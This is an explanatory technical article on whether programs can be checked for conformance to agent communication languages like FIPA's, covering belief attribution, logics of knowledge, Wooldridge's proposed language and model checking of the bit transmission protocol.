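The second example uses a logic of knowledge in which, roughly, a program knows p if p is true in every state of the whole system where the program's own local state is the same. A counterexample is again short: one such state in which p is false. This supports the co-NP claim for simple statements about what one agent knows. But messages might also be about what the seller knows about the buyer's knowledge of the seller, and so on to any depth. Validity in the standard logic of knowledge for two or more agents is PSPACE-complete, and most researchers believe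 that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than those in co-NP. The second result therefore presumably depends on a restriction on the formulas or on how the framework represents states.

"Verifiable" has to mean "decidable" here. If it meant "checkable in polynomial time", neither example would qualify unless every problem in co-NP turned out to be solvable in polynomial time.

### Why FIPA's logic fails

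FIPA writes its conditions in a logic called SL, which has operators for mental attitudes and quantifiers such as "for every order" and "there is an action". Because of the quantifiers, no algorithm can decide for every SL formula whether it is valid, that is, true in all models. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proved this in 1936 for first-order logic, which SL contains. A theorem prover may find a derivation if one exists, but it may search forever if none does, and an observer still waiting for the result can't tell which is the case.

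This is an obstacle to the test as formulated above, because T(π_i, l) ⊨ ⟦m⟧_C is a claim about all models that fit the description. A condition written in SL may still be checkable, because an observer who has one particular finite model doesn't need to know what is true in all the others.

For example, take the three-state model of the shop and add 40 orders. The observer wants to know whether, for every order that a customer has paid for, the seller believes that it will ship. The observer can go through the 40 orders and, for each one, check every state that the seller considers possible, of which there are at most three. Doing this in all three states of the model takes at most 3 × 40 × 3 = 360 lookups and gives a definite answer, even though the formula belongs to an undecidable logic. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) later applied model checking, which works on finite-state systems, to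 the problem of whether agents implement a message semantics. They used a programming language in which agents have explicit mental states.

For this to work, the program must have a finite model. In Wooldridge's 1999 account of agent programs, every variable can hold any natural number, so a program can have infinitely many local states. For such programs, even a question that doesn't involve belief, such as whether the seller ever sends a particular message while its stock count is zero, is undecidable in general. An engineer can often get around this by limiting the range of the variables or by finding a proof for the particular program, since undecidability only rules out a method that works for every program.

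Wooldridge doesn't seem to have regarded undecidability as the main difficulty. The language he proposed in 1999 as a verifiable alternative has a semantics in a quantified logic of knowledge and time, which is undecidable for the same reason as SL. His complaint about FIPA in that paper is that nobody understood how to attribute FIPA's kind of mental states to programs. In terms of the framework, the observer can't write down T(π_i, l), because no rule determines which formulas about belief and intention are true of a given piece of code. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication*, which Wooldridge wrote years later with Vieira, Moreira and others, repeats the complaint that there is in general no way to attribute such states to programs.

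The observer also can't fill in ⟦...⟧_S from the standard alone, because the specification doesn't include the semantics of SL (Agerri 2006, *Motivational Attitudes and Norms in a unified Agent Communication Language*).

### Does Avi believe that it is raining?

The critics of Arcol who came up with the $5 message make a separate argument that doesn't depend on the properties of any logic. Suppose an agent called Avi sends an agent called Bob the message "inform(raining)", and an inspector has Avi's complete code and knows everything about its surroundings. How can the inspector tell whether Avi believes it is raining?

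An observer cannot check the beliefs of most practical agents by looking for a string such as "raining" in a data structure called "beliefs", because these agents have no such structure. A program that closes a greenhouse roof when a moisture reading goes above 0.7 has only a number and a threshold. It would be strange if this program could have no beliefs about rain merely because its programmer never made a list with the right name, so an explicit entry is not necessary for belief.

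It isn't sufficient either. Two agents may have identical "beliefs" lists and still act very differently because the rest of their code is different. One might close the roof whenever "raining" appears in its list, while the other uses its list to store whatever its neighbours have told it and never reads it again. It would be hard to argue that both believe it is raining just because their lists match.

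The critics say that if the inspector no longer requires explicit entries, anyone can claim anything about what the agent believes. The inspector can then only ask the designer, and Avi complies if its designer says so. Compliance would depend on the documentation rather than on what the program does or how it works, so a designer could establish it by adding a comment to the code that declares the program correct.

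McCarthy's criteria for ascribing beliefs exclude many claims, so "anyone can claim anything" is too strong. One criterion is that the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. If the greenhouse program's purpose is to keep the plants dry, and it leaves the roof open through every shower, it's not plausible that it believes it is raining each time. But the criteria can leave more than one candidate. For example, they allow both ways of linking the seller's stock variable to its beliefs, and one made all its "in stock" messages sincere while the other made none sincere. A conformance test needs a single verdict, so the critics' argument works even if they claim only that code and surroundings narrow down an agent's beliefs without fixing them.

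Some other messages are harder to check than "inform". If Avi asks Bob to make it rain, the inspector has to find out whether Avi believes that Bob can do this, but Avi's code may contain nothing that corresponds to such a belief.

The Avi argument goes further than Wooldridge's complaint. Wooldridge wrote that we do not *currently* understand how to attribute mental states to programs, so somebody might still work it out. If the Avi argument is right, there may be no single correct attribution. Somebody has to choose a rule that connects programs to beliefs, and everyone else who uses the language has to accept it.

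### Expensive checks and private programs

Even if everyone agreed on a rule and limited their messages to a decidable logic, the check might still require too much computation. The co-NP result for the propositional framework concerns a single local state, but a conformance check must cover every state in which the program sends something. If the seller and the buyer each have 20 yes-or-no variables, they have about a trillion joint states. Messages waiting for delivery add more. A queue of ten messages, each using any of FIPA's 22 acts, has more than 26 trillion possible sequences of acts, without counting differences in the messages' content.

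Rakib (2011) studied how far standard model checking scales, using two easily scaled problems in which several agents reason together. Both the complexity analysis and the experiments suggested that instances of a reasonable size were unlikely to be tractable for an unmodified standard model checker. These problems involved reasoning under limits on time, memory and communication, so the numbers don't apply directly to checking sincerity. But a seller that combines database entries before answering a question is reasoning in a similar way. Engineers can reduce the computation by leaving irrelevant variables out of the model, but they then have to show that those variables are irrelevant.

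The last obstacle is lack of access, which would remain even with unlimited computing power. A firm that sells through an agent has good commercial reasons to keep the agent's code secret, and the buyer sees only the agent's messages. Looking at the shelf doesn't reveal whether the seller lied, because the shelf is empty both in state 2 of the shop model, where "the lens is in stock" is an honest mistake, and in state 3, where it is a lie. The two states differ in a variable in the seller's memory.

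The firm could let an auditor read the code under a confidentiality agreement. This would help, but the buyer would have to trust the auditor and trust that the firm is running the version the auditor read. Even then, the auditor would need a rule for finding beliefs in the code. Agerri lists "grounded" and "public" as separate requirements for a communication language, and finds that languages with a mentalistic semantics meet neither. Publishing the source code would not ground the word "believes", and even with an agreed definition of the word, the buyer would still need access to the code.

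### What if the designer publishes the rule?

A designer, who knows how the program works, might reply that publishing the rule that connects it to beliefs solves the Avi problem. For the shop, the rule could be that the seller believes an item is in stock exactly when its stock count is above zero. Sincerity then becomes an ordinary assertion about the code, that the count for x must be above zero at every instruction that sends "item x is in stock". Programmers routinely check assertions like this, and they don't need modal logic to do it.

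This reply is good, within limits. It may be enough for a company that runs both the seller and the buyer. It also at least partly answers the charge that compliance is only a matter of documentation, because a program can violate its designer's published rule, for example if some path through the code sends the message with a count of zero.

The rule about stock counts covers only one kind of belief. FIPA's "inform" also requires that the sender not believe that the receiver already has an opinion on the statement. A designer can easily satisfy this with a rule that gives the seller no beliefs about buyers. For "agree", the designer needs a rule for intentions, and the obvious one is that the seller counts as intending to dispatch the lens if the dispatch is in its job queue. But FIPA requires intentions to persist, so the checker must also examine the program's possible runs, which again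 increases the computation needed.

The rule that defines the seller's beliefs must also fit FIPA's logic, in which an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs (logical omniscience). The designer therefore can't count only the entries in the seller's database as beliefs, but would have to include everything that follows from them. If the entries include general rules with quantifiers, no algorithm can always decide whether the seller believes a given sentence. The observer who had avoided undecidability by working with one finite model would then face it again when applying the definition of belief.

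Different designers will also publish different rules. One shop's seller might believe that a lens is in stock when the count is above zero, and another's only when somebody has scanned the shelf within the past hour. Both can conform, but an "inform" from the first shop gives the buyer weaker assurance. A buyer would have to read each seller's rule to know how much assurance its messages give, which a shared language was supposed to make unnecessary. And as long as the code stays private, the buyer can't check whether the program follows the rule.

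The most serious problem is that the designer has an interest in the result. The designer could stipulate that the seller believes the lens is in stock exactly when it is executing the instruction that says so. Every such message would then be sincere by definition, whatever the record shows. The KD45 axioms of belief allow this. They are all satisfied if, while sending, the seller considers possible only states in which it is sending and the lens is there, and at all other times considers possible only states in which it isn't sending, provided the model has at least one state of each kind.

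A human reviewer would reject the rule immediately, because a belief that lasts for one instruction and plays no part in anything else the seller does hardly counts as a belief. It could also be rejected under McCarthy's criteria, which require that beliefs change in reasonable ways and account for what the machine does. But both objections depend on judgement, and a more patient designer could find a less blatant rule. The standard could prevent this by fixing one rule for everybody in advance, but that rule would have to apply to programs nobody has written yet, whatever variables they have.

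## How can knowledge and belief be attributed to an ordinary program?

By the time Wooldridge described the problem, there was already a single rule for attributing knowledge, though not belief, to any program. Joseph Halpern and his colleagues had developed it for reasoning about processes in computer systems. The rule depends only on which situations the program can tell apart, so applying it doesn't require finding anything inside the program that looks like a belief. If a program's variables and its place in the code could be exactly the same whether or not it is raining, the program doesn't know whether it is raining.

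Wooldridge's *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency* (2000) calls a theory of agency computationally grounded if we can interpret it in terms of a concrete computational model. Wooldridge considered this essential for any claim that a theory expresses properties of real systems. In BDI logics, someone has to supply the relation between a state and the states the agent considers possible. Halpern's rule derives this relation from the program and its surroundings.

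### Knowledge as sameness of local state

A global state consists of the state of the environment and the local state of every agent. A run is one complete possible history, which assigns a global state to each moment 0, 1, 2 and so on. An interpreted system is the set of all runs, together with a statement of which basic facts hold in each state. Agent i knows p at a given moment of a run if p holds at every moment of every run where i's local state is the same:

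```
K_i p holds at (r, m)  iff  p holds at every (r', m')
                            where r'_i(m') = r_i(m)
```

Here r_i(m) is i's local state at moment m of run r. "Has the same local state as" is an equivalence relation, so the S5 principles follow from the definition.

Suppose a shop has one lens and expects no deliveries. The seller's stock record starts at 1, and the till sets it to 0 immediately when a customer buys the lens over the counter. The seller answers the buyer's question once, with "yes" if the record is 1 and "no" if it is 0, and the buyer receives the answer in the same step. The seller's local state is its record and any reply it has sent, and the buyer's local state is only the reply. The system can reach five states.

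| State | Lens on the shelf? | Record | Reply | What the seller knows | What the buyer knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | 1 | none | lens is there | nothing about the lens |
| b | no | 0 | none | lens is gone | nothing about the lens |
| c | yes | 1 | "yes" | lens is there | lens was there at the time of the reply |
| d | no | 0 | "yes" | lens is gone | lens was there at the time of the reply |
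| e | no | 0 | "no" | lens is gone | lens is gone |

In state c, the seller knows that the lens is there because no other state combines record 1 with the reply "yes". The buyer doesn't know whether the lens is still there because it can't tell c from d, in which somebody has bought the lens since the reply. In state e, the buyer knows that the lens is gone. The seller's local state occurs only in e, so the seller knows that the buyer knows this.

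Suppose a clerk updates the record by hand some time after each sale. The system can then reach two more states, f and g, in which the shelf is empty but the record is still 1. In f the seller has not replied, and in g it has replied "yes". The seller can't tell a from f or c from g, so it never knows that the lens is there, although its code hasn't changed. It still knows that the lens is gone whenever the record is 0, because the record only reaches 0 after a sale.

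An auditor therefore needs a description of the shop as well as the code. A designer could cheat by leaving f and g out of the description, which would make the seller's guesses count as knowledge. But whether the clerk is slow is an ordinary fact about the shop that anyone can investigate, unlike the choice of which variable to call "belief". The rule also covers the greenhouse program that has no entry called "raining". That program knows that it is raining if it is raining in every reachable state with the program's present moisture reading and place in the code.

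### A language that requires knowledge

Wooldridge used this rule in the language he proposed in 1999 as a proof of concept, not as a serious candidate for a standard. Each agent is a program with a finite number of variables, each holding a natural number. The program is a graph whose nodes are places in the code and whose arrows are statements. Each statement has a condition on the variables, an action and a next place. At each step, exactly one program executes one statement whose condition holds, and only that program's variables and place in the code change. The model has no separate environment, so a shelf that customers can empty has to be modelled as another program.

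The content of a message can be any formula of a logic of knowledge and time. The same logic expresses the conditions on senders. The formula do_i(α) means that agent i is now performing action α. Besides F ("eventually") and G ("from now on, always"), the logic has two versions of "until". The strong version, a U b, means that b will hold at some moment and that a holds until then. The weak version, a W b, is also true if b never holds but a holds forever.

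The language has four performatives, and in the table i is the sender and j the receiver.

| Message | What must hold when i sends it | Rational effect |
|---|---|---|
| inform(φ) | K_i φ | F K_j φ |
| ask-whether(φ) | ¬(K_i φ ∨ K_i ¬φ) | j eventually informs i that φ, that ¬φ, or that j doesn't know whether φ |
| commit(α, φ) | K_i ¬(¬do_i(α) W φ) | j eventually knows the same |
| refrain(α, φ) | K_i (¬do_i(α) W φ) | j eventually knows the same |

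An agent that commits must know that it will perform α before φ becomes true, and an agent that refrains must know that it won't perform α until φ becomes true. As in FIPA, the receiver doesn't have to bring about the rational effect. Unlike FIPA's "inform", the "inform" here has no condition about what the receiver already believes, so the agent that closed a deal by repeating "the price is $5" is allowed to repeat it if it knows the price.

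Communication is synchronous, meaning that a sender waits until the receiver executes an action called "recv". Two further axioms describe this, and both need repair. Under the first, if i sends a message, then i performs no action until j receives the message. But sending is itself an action, and j can't receive at the same moment because only one program acts at a time, so the axiom, read literally, rules out every message. It works if the waiting starts at the next moment. The second axiom should prevent j from receiving before i has sent anything, but it uses the strong "until", which requires that another message always follow, so no conversation can end.

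The published definition of knowledge needs a bigger correction, because K_i in Wooldridge's formal models compares only moments within a single run. In a run where nobody ever buys the lens, the lens is there throughout, so the buyer counts as knowing this before it has received any message. If it then asks whether the lens is there, it violates the condition for ask-whether. The checks below instead compare moments across all runs, as interpreted systems do. Under that definition the buyer doesn't yet know whether the lens is there, so its question meets the condition.

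### Eight lines of code

Wooldridge illustrated the language with a short program for agent i, which sends messages to agent j about its own variable x. In slightly reworded form, it is:

```
0: x := 5
1: if x = 5, go to 3
2: inform j that x ≠ 5
3: refrain from telling j "x > 6" until x = 7
4: if x > 6, go to 7
5: x := x + 1
6: go to 4
7: inform j that x > 6
```

He claimed that this program respects the semantics and called the proof straightforward but somewhat lengthy. He didn't print the proof, but the program has only one path, so we can check each message directly.

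| Lines executed | x afterwards | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 5 | none, since line 1 jumps over line 2 |
| 3 | 5 | refrain |
| 4, 5, 6 | 6 | none |
| 4, 5, 6 | 7 | none |
| 4, 7 | 7 | inform that x > 6 |

The program's local state is "at line 7, with x = 7". Since x is part of the local state, it is 7 in every state that the program can't distinguish from this one. The program therefore knows that x > 6, as "inform" requires.

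The local state is "at line 3, with x = 5", and the program must know that it won't send the line 7 message until x = 7. No other program can change x or move this program to another line. From line 3 it can only go through the loop, which it leaves when x = 7, so it can't reach line 7 earlier. If other programs take all the remaining turns, x stays at 5 and the program never sends the message. The weak "until" allows this, so the condition holds on every run.

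**Line 2** would send a message with false content, but the program never executes it, and a program violates the semantics only by sending a message.

If we delete line 1, the program sets x to 5 and then informs j that x ≠ 5. Since x is 5 in its local state, the program knows the opposite of what it asserts, and this one reachable violation is enough to make it non-conforming. A programmer could also catch the error with an ordinary assertion that x ≠ 5 whenever the program executes line 2. The logic of knowledge becomes useful when a message is about something outside the sender's memory, such as a shelf or what another agent knows.

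The receiver can know things without storing any sentences. Suppose j's program executes "recv" twice and then idles. It can reach its final place in the code only after i has executed line 7, so at that point j knows that x > 6. However, Wooldridge defined every action, including "recv", as a fixed function on the acting program's own memory, so a buyer that receives "yes" ends up in the same local state as one that receives "no". Receivers in this model can learn that a message has arrived but not what it contains, so a usable version would need a different receive action for each message.

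### Does a committed agent ever have to act?

Suppose the seller commits to dispatching the lens before the buyer cancels. Wooldridge commented that his use of the weak "until" allows for the condition never to come true, and hence for the action never to take place. On this reading, if the buyer never cancels, the seller may leave the lens on the shelf forever. The printed formula has a different consequence. Write D for do_i(dispatch) and C for "the buyer has cancelled":

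```
1. ¬D W C     =  (¬D U C) ∨ G ¬D       definition of W
2. ¬(¬D W C)  =  ¬(¬D U C) ∧ ¬G ¬D     negate both sides
3. ¬G ¬D      =  F D                   "not never" is "eventually"
```

A seller that commits must know the formula on the left of line 2. Whatever an agent knows is true, so F D is true and the seller will dispatch the lens. The other half of line 2 rules out a cancellation before the dispatch or at the same moment. Wooldridge was right that the buyer might never cancel, but it doesn't follow that the seller might never dispatch. Replacing W with U inside the negation would give the meaning he described, by removing F D from line 2.

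The printed version is better for the buyer, because the weaker commitment wouldn't help buyers who never cancel. But the printed version is very hard for a program to satisfy. Wooldridge's definition of a run allows one program to take every turn from some moment on. If that can happen, the seller never knows that it will act again and can't properly commit to anything. The usual remedy is a fairness assumption, under which a program that keeps being able to act eventually does so.

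### What the change to knowledge costs

With the slow clerk, every "in stock" message violates the semantics, and the auditor judges a seller that trusts a slightly outdated record the same way as one that lies. The seller could avoid the violation by sending "my record shows a lens in stock", which it does know. The buyer then has to judge how reliable the record is, but this message may well inform it better than an unqualified claim would.

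Wooldridge's "commit" also replaces intention with knowledge of one's own future acts. A seller may intend to dispatch a lens even though its job queue sometimes loses orders. The seller could sincerely agree under FIPA's definition, but it can't commit under Wooldridge's, because on some possible run the dispatch never happens. Conversely, an agent can know that it will do something without intending to. If a bug makes a program charge every customer twice, and the faulty code is certain to run, the program knows that it will charge the next customer twice and may commit to doing so.

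The problem of logical omniscience also remains. Suppose a program stores the product of two 300-digit prime numbers. The factors of the product are the same in every state, so in the logic the program knows them, even if nobody has ever been able to calculate them. It may therefore "inform" another agent of a factor it has merely guessed, if the guess is certain to be right. It may not ask another agent whether the smaller factor ends in 3, because it already counts as knowing the answer. This rules out many of the questions one program would ask another.

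### True, visible, perceived and known

When a seller agent doesn't know what is on the shelf, an engineer will want to find out why. *Reasoning about Visibility, Perception, and Knowledge* (Wooldridge and Lomuscio, 2000) presents VSK logic, which distinguishes what is true of the environment, what is visible to the agent, what the agent perceives and what it knows. The logic is grounded in a general model of agents that resembles a finite-state machine.

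A seller might have a camera above the shelf. The lens may be on the shelf but not visible to the camera because a box hides it. It may be visible, but the image may be too coarse for the sensor to register it. Or the sensor may register it, but the program may discard the image before updating its memory. Each description depends on a different part of the system: what the environment leaves visible, what the sensor registers, or what the program stores. Relationships between the operators correspond to properties of the agent's architecture. For example, if an agent perceives everything visible, its sensor misses nothing it could have picked up.

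This helps diagnose ignorance but not honest mistakes, because VSK logic has no operator for belief. It also has none for desire or intention. Su, Sattar and colleagues (2005) suggested in *Observation-based Model for BDI-Agents* that the technical obstacle was the S5 axioms, which interpreted systems impose and these attitudes don't satisfy.

### Making room for false beliefs

Su and colleagues defined belief, desire and intention in the same way as knowledge, but over fewer runs. Each agent has three sets of runs, all drawn from those that are really possible. B contains the runs that the agent considers possible, D the runs in B that it desires, and I the runs in which it acts on its intentions. The agent believes p if, in every run in B, p holds at every moment when the agent's local state is the same as it is now. Replacing B with D defines desire, and replacing it with I defines intention.

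For the shop with the slow clerk, let B contain only the runs in which the clerk updates the record as soon as somebody buys the lens. In state f, the shelf is empty, but the record is still 1 and the seller hasn't replied. In the runs in B, the seller has the same local state as in f only when the lens is in stock, so in f it falsely believes that the lens is in stock. If it tells the buyer so, it is sincere but mistaken, as FIPA intended.

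Whether a program has a belief now depends on its local state and the set B, which somebody has to supply. In the paper's model-checking method, three internal programs generate each agent's three sets. Each is a restricted version of the program that describes the whole system. Su and colleagues wrote that it would be satisfying to derive such a model from a C or Java program, but they worked with abstract finite-state programs. Nothing in an ordinary shop program's code singles out B, so its designer would have to write the extra programs.

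The designer's interest in the result is therefore a problem again. Suppose B contains only the runs in which nobody takes the lens. If the record is 1, the seller believes that the lens is in stock. If the record is 0, the seller's local state occurs nowhere in B, so any claim about every matching moment is trivially true. The seller then believes everything, including that the lens is in stock, so it meets the sincerity condition whatever it says.

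Su and colleagues called it a drawback that agents in their model can have inconsistent beliefs. To remedy this, they gave each agent an ordered list of belief sets, and the agent uses the first one that fits its local state. It chooses among several sets of desires and intentions in a similar way. If the last belief set on the list contains all possible runs, it includes the actual run, so some set always fits. A seller with record 0 would then fall back on the full set and believe that the lens is gone.

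Requiring consistent beliefs limits how much the designer's choice of B can affect whether a message is sincere. Because B contains only possible runs, an agent believes everything it knows. If its beliefs are consistent, it also can't believe something it knows is false. So for any consistent choice of B, a message is sincere if the sender knows its content is true and insincere if the sender knows it is false. For example, the slow clerk's "in stock" is insincere when the record is 0. The choice of B matters only when the sender knows neither, as with "in stock" when the record is 1. An auditor could judge many messages by checking only what the sender knows, and consider B only for the rest.

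This approach handles desire and intention less well. Because D is part of B, the agent desires everything it believes, so a seller that believes the courier will be late also desires that the courier be late. Su and colleagues read the desire operator more cautiously, to mean that the agent's goal implies the statement. The set I need not be part of B, so the agent does not automatically intend what it believes. But anything that happens on every run in I counts as intended, including anything inevitable.

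In a small experiment, Su and colleagues had two robots clean a grid of nine squares. One robot initially believed that three squares were dirty, although one of them was clean. A model checker confirmed that whenever this robot believed a certain square was dirty, both robots would eventually go there and clean it. It also showed that the robot might intend to go to the square it was wrong about but never clean it, because it might discover that the square was already clean. *Observation-Based Logic of Knowledge, Belief, Desire and Intention* (Su, Yue and colleagues, 2006) presents a later model that also includes knowledge, so that one logic covers all four attitudes.

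### Belief as a stored sentence

None of these changes removes omniscience, because belief is still defined as truth in every state of some set. Alechina and Logan argued in *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents* that logics based on accessibility relations are problematic accounts of what agents believe, even when the relations come from interpreted systems. They argued for syntactic logics, which treat beliefs as sentences.

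Emiliano Lorini's belief bases combine stored sentences with possible worlds. Each agent has a base of formulas about the world or about the contents of other agents' bases. A state consists of all the agents' bases and the basic facts. An agent considers a state possible if every formula in its present base is true there. It explicitly believes what its base contains and implicitly believes what follows from it. If the seller's entries together imply that no lens is left, but no routine has combined them, the seller believes this only implicitly. A standard could therefore require explicit belief for sincerity, so that an agent would not count as lying just because it had failed to run a query.

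Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) added weights to the formulas. The strength of an implicit belief depends on how much the agent could remove from its base and still draw the conclusion. Suppose the seller's base contains three formulas:

| Formula | Weight |
|---|---|
| one lens arrived | 3 |
| nobody has taken it | 2 |
| if one lens arrived and nobody has taken it, a lens is in stock | 5 |

The conclusion that a lens is in stock needs all three formulas. No formula has a weight of 1 or less, so the conclusion survives the removal of any formulas with a total weight of up to 1. It does not survive the removal of the second formula, which has weight 2, so the seller implicitly believes it with strength 1. If a recount raises the second formula's weight to 4, the first formula will have the lowest weight and the strength will rise to 2. This assumes that the model includes states in which each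 of the formulas fails. A communication language could require a minimum strength for "inform", although Lorini and Rozplokhas don't propose one.

Weights also allow for a measure of disagreement in a group. Lorini and Rozplokhas describe a committee in which two members disagree about whether a project is innovative and two others about the quality of its consortium. To combine the members' bases, one adds up the weights they give to each formula. The committee's disagreement is the smallest total weight whose removal makes the combined base consistent. If each of the four opinions has weight 1 and everything else in the base has at least that weight, the disagreement is 2, because one opinion on each question has to go. A single agent's base may also be inconsistent. This suits a seller whose stock tables contradict each other better than FIPA's approach, which requires beliefs to be consistent.

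In this approach, a program has an explicit belief because of an entry in its data, so the Avi argument's objections to relying on such entries still apply.

### Intention as the preferred way to carry out one's plans

A seller that has agreed to dispatch a lens may later receive a better offer for it. Leask, in *GROVE*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham, set out a model of when an agent should keep, change or drop its intentions in such cases. The agent has goals and a library of plans, and a plan may contain subgoals with plans of their own. These form goal-plan trees, from which the model obtains what the agent intends:

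1. It derives traces from the trees, which are sequences of steps that would achieve a goal.
2. It combines traces for different goals into interleavings, which are possible orders for carrying out several plans together.
3. It discards the interleavings that the agent can't execute.
4. It orders the rest by the agent's preferences, and the agent commits to the most preferred one.

An intention is thus true when it appears in the most preferred executable interleaving, so marking a job "dispatch" isn't enough if no executable order of steps includes it.

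Leask's running example is a Mars rover that collects rock samples. The rover sees an interesting new rock and intends to collect it, but drops the intention when the rock turns out to be the tip of a huge boulder. Later, one of its samples falls into the collection bin by accident, and the rover drops its intention to deposit that sample because the goal has already been achieved. Another sample falls on the ground, and the rover should try to pick it up, since a mishap alone is no reason to abandon the goal.

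The model also has the agent give up an intention when it prefers an incompatible alternative, even if it has already made progress. This matters for "agree" messages. Cohen and Levesque's basic definition requires the seller to keep its goal until it believes that the lens is with the courier or never will be. A GROVE seller can sincerely intend at noon to dispatch the lens, then drop that intention at one o'clock because a richer customer wants the only one. Its agreement was sincere on this account, but the buyer can rely on it only if the seller's preferences give enough weight to keeping agreements.

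Considering every possible future execution may take too much computation, so Leask also describes a bounded version that samples executions and gives conditions under which the agent still commits to a rational one. If the sampling is random, two sellers with the same beliefs, plans and preferences may intend different things, so someone checking a message also needs to know which executions each seller considered.

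## How does a model checker decide what an agent knows or believes?

Wooldridge's eight-line program has only one path, so a few lines of reasoning were enough to show what it knew at each message. With a second agent and an unreliable network, there are soon too many possible situations to work through by hand. A model checker can do this instead, because it needs only the states that the system can reach, and each agent's local state in every one, to apply the definition of knowledge as sameness of local state.

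Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, survey the method, which extends an older one for temporal logic. The checker starts with the smallest parts of a formula and finds the set of states where each part is true:

1. **Reachable states.** Start with the initial states, add every state that one step can reach from them, and repeat until nothing new appears.
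2. **Basic facts.** Label each state with the basic facts that hold there.
3. **Groups.** For each agent, group together the states in which its local state is the same.
4. **Knowledge.** To find where agent i knows p, take the states where p is false and mark every state that shares a group with one of them. The agent knows p in the unmarked states.
5. **Time.** To find where p can eventually become true, start with the p-states, add every state that has a step into the set, and repeat. To find where p can stay true forever, start with the p-states and keep removing those with no step to a state that is still in the set.

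A set is called a fixed point if another round leaves it unchanged. The checker always reaches one if there are finitely many states. The system satisfies the whole formula if every initial state is in the final set.

### A bit, a lossy channel and an acknowledgement

In the bit transmission protocol, a sender tries to deliver a bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver. The channel may lose messages in either direction but never alters them. The sender repeats the bit until an acknowledgement arrives. The receiver does nothing until it has the bit and then sends acknowledgements forever. Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, print code for this protocol and the resulting model, which has six reachable states if we ignore the record of what the channel last did.

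| State | Bit | Acknowledgement arrived? | Receiver has | Next states | Receiver can't tell it from | Sender can't tell it from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no | nothing | 1, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | no | 0 | 2, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | yes | 0 | 3 | 2 | none |
| 4 | 1 | no | nothing | 4, 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | no | 1 | 5, 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | yes | 1 | 6 | 5 | none |

Let p be "the bit is 0", which is false in states 4, 5 and 6. The checker marks these states, and also marks state 1 because the receiver can't tell it from state 4. This leaves states 2 and 3, where K_R p holds, so the receiver knows the bit as soon as it receives it.

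To evaluate K_S K_R p, the checker applies the same step to the set of states where K_R p is true. K_R p is false in states 1, 4, 5 and 6, and the sender can't tell state 2 from state 1, so K_S K_R p is true only in state 3. The sender therefore doesn't know that the receiver knows the bit until an acknowledgement arrives.

The receiver can't tell state 3 from state 2, so it never knows that the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The checker tests for this by following both agents' links for any number of steps. The receiver's link leads from state 3 to state 2, the sender's from state 2 to state 1, and the receiver's from state 1 to state 4, where the bit is 1. So the bit is not common knowledge even after the acknowledgement, which agrees with a well-known result about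 faulty channels.

To check whether an acknowledgement always arrives eventually, the checker looks for a run without one. It starts with states 1, 2, 4 and 5 and removes none of them, because each can step to itself when the channel loses everything. An acknowledgement is therefore not guaranteed. For this reason, the code by Lomuscio and colleagues includes a fairness condition, which restricts the check to runs where the channel works in both directions infinitely often. Every such run reaches state 3 or state 6.

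We can use the same steps to check whether an agent conforms to the rules of a communication language. Suppose an acknowledgement means "I know the bit" in a language that, like Wooldridge's, requires senders to know what they assert. The receiver sends acknowledgements in states 2, 3, 5 and 6. In states 2 and 3 it knows that the bit is 0, and in states 5 and 6 it knows that the bit is 1, so it conforms.

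### An acknowledgement sent too early

Raimondi and Lomuscio, in *Automatic verification of deontic interpreted systems by model checking via OBDD's*, consider two faulty receivers, one of which may fail to send acknowledgements. If an acknowledgement does arrive, the sender still learns that the receiver has the bit, since the receiver can't send one without it. But the sender may never get an acknowledgement, even over a fair channel, because the receiver might never send one.

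The other receiver may acknowledge a bit that it hasn't received. (The printed protocol doesn't allow this receiver to acknowledge while it is empty, which contradicts the prose. The calculation follows the prose.) If an early acknowledgement arrives when the bit is 0, the system enters a new state 7, where the sender has its acknowledgement and the receiver has nothing. State 8 is the same with bit 1. The receiver can't tell these two states apart, so K_R p is false in state 7. The sender can't tell state 3 from state 7, so K_S K_R p is now false in state 3. The possibility of an early acknowledgement deprives the sender of this knowledge even on runs where the receiver works perfectly, which is the same effect the slow clerk had on the seller.

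Raimondi and Lomuscio therefore add a weaker operator. They divide each agent's local states into correct and faulty ones. The sender knows p *on the assumption that the receiver works correctly* if p holds in every state that the sender can't distinguish from the current one and in which the receiver's local state is correct. In state 3, the only state that meets both conditions is state 3, so on that assumption the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit. The same is true in state 7, where state 3 is again the only state that meets both conditions, even though the receiver doesn't have the bit in state 7.

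This operator can therefore attribute something false to an agent, so it is more like belief than knowledge. Under it, a sender that trusts an early acknowledgement would count as honest but mistaken. Someone still has to specify which states are faulty, but that should be easier to determine from the receiver's specification than which runs another agent "considers possible". The operator also has a familiar defect. If the sender could see the fault, there would be no states left to consider, and the sender would count as knowing everything.

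*Automatic verification of multi-agent systems by model checking* (Raimondi and Lomuscio, 2005) extends the assumption to groups of agents. Its printed definition covers states where at least one member of the group works correctly, but its algorithm, like its description in words, covers only states where all members do.

### Storing sets of states as decision diagrams

Six states fit in a table, but a hundred yes-or-no variables can have more than 10^30 combinations, so many checkers represent a set of states by a formula that is true in exactly those states. For the original protocol, let b mean "the bit is 1", r "the receiver has the bit" and k "an acknowledgement has arrived". An acknowledgement can't arrive before the bit does, so the six reachable states are exactly those where ¬k ∨ r is true.

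An ordered binary decision diagram stores such a formula as a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. Here the first question is whether k is true. If it is false, the state is in the set; if it is true, the value of r determines whether the state is in the set. The diagram omits b because its value makes no difference. For a given order of questions, every formula has exactly one reduced diagram, so the checker can easily detect when a set has stopped changing.

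Suppose 100 independent pairs of agents run the protocol. Together they have 6^100 reachable states, or about 6.5 × 10^77. If the questions come in the order k_1, r_1, k_2, r_2 and so on, the diagram needs only 200 questions. If all the k questions come before all the r questions, the diagram must distinguish all 2^100 combinations of answers to the first hundred. A poor order can make an easy problem impractical to solve. The model checker MCMAS offers four ways of grouping variables at the start and can reorder them during a run.

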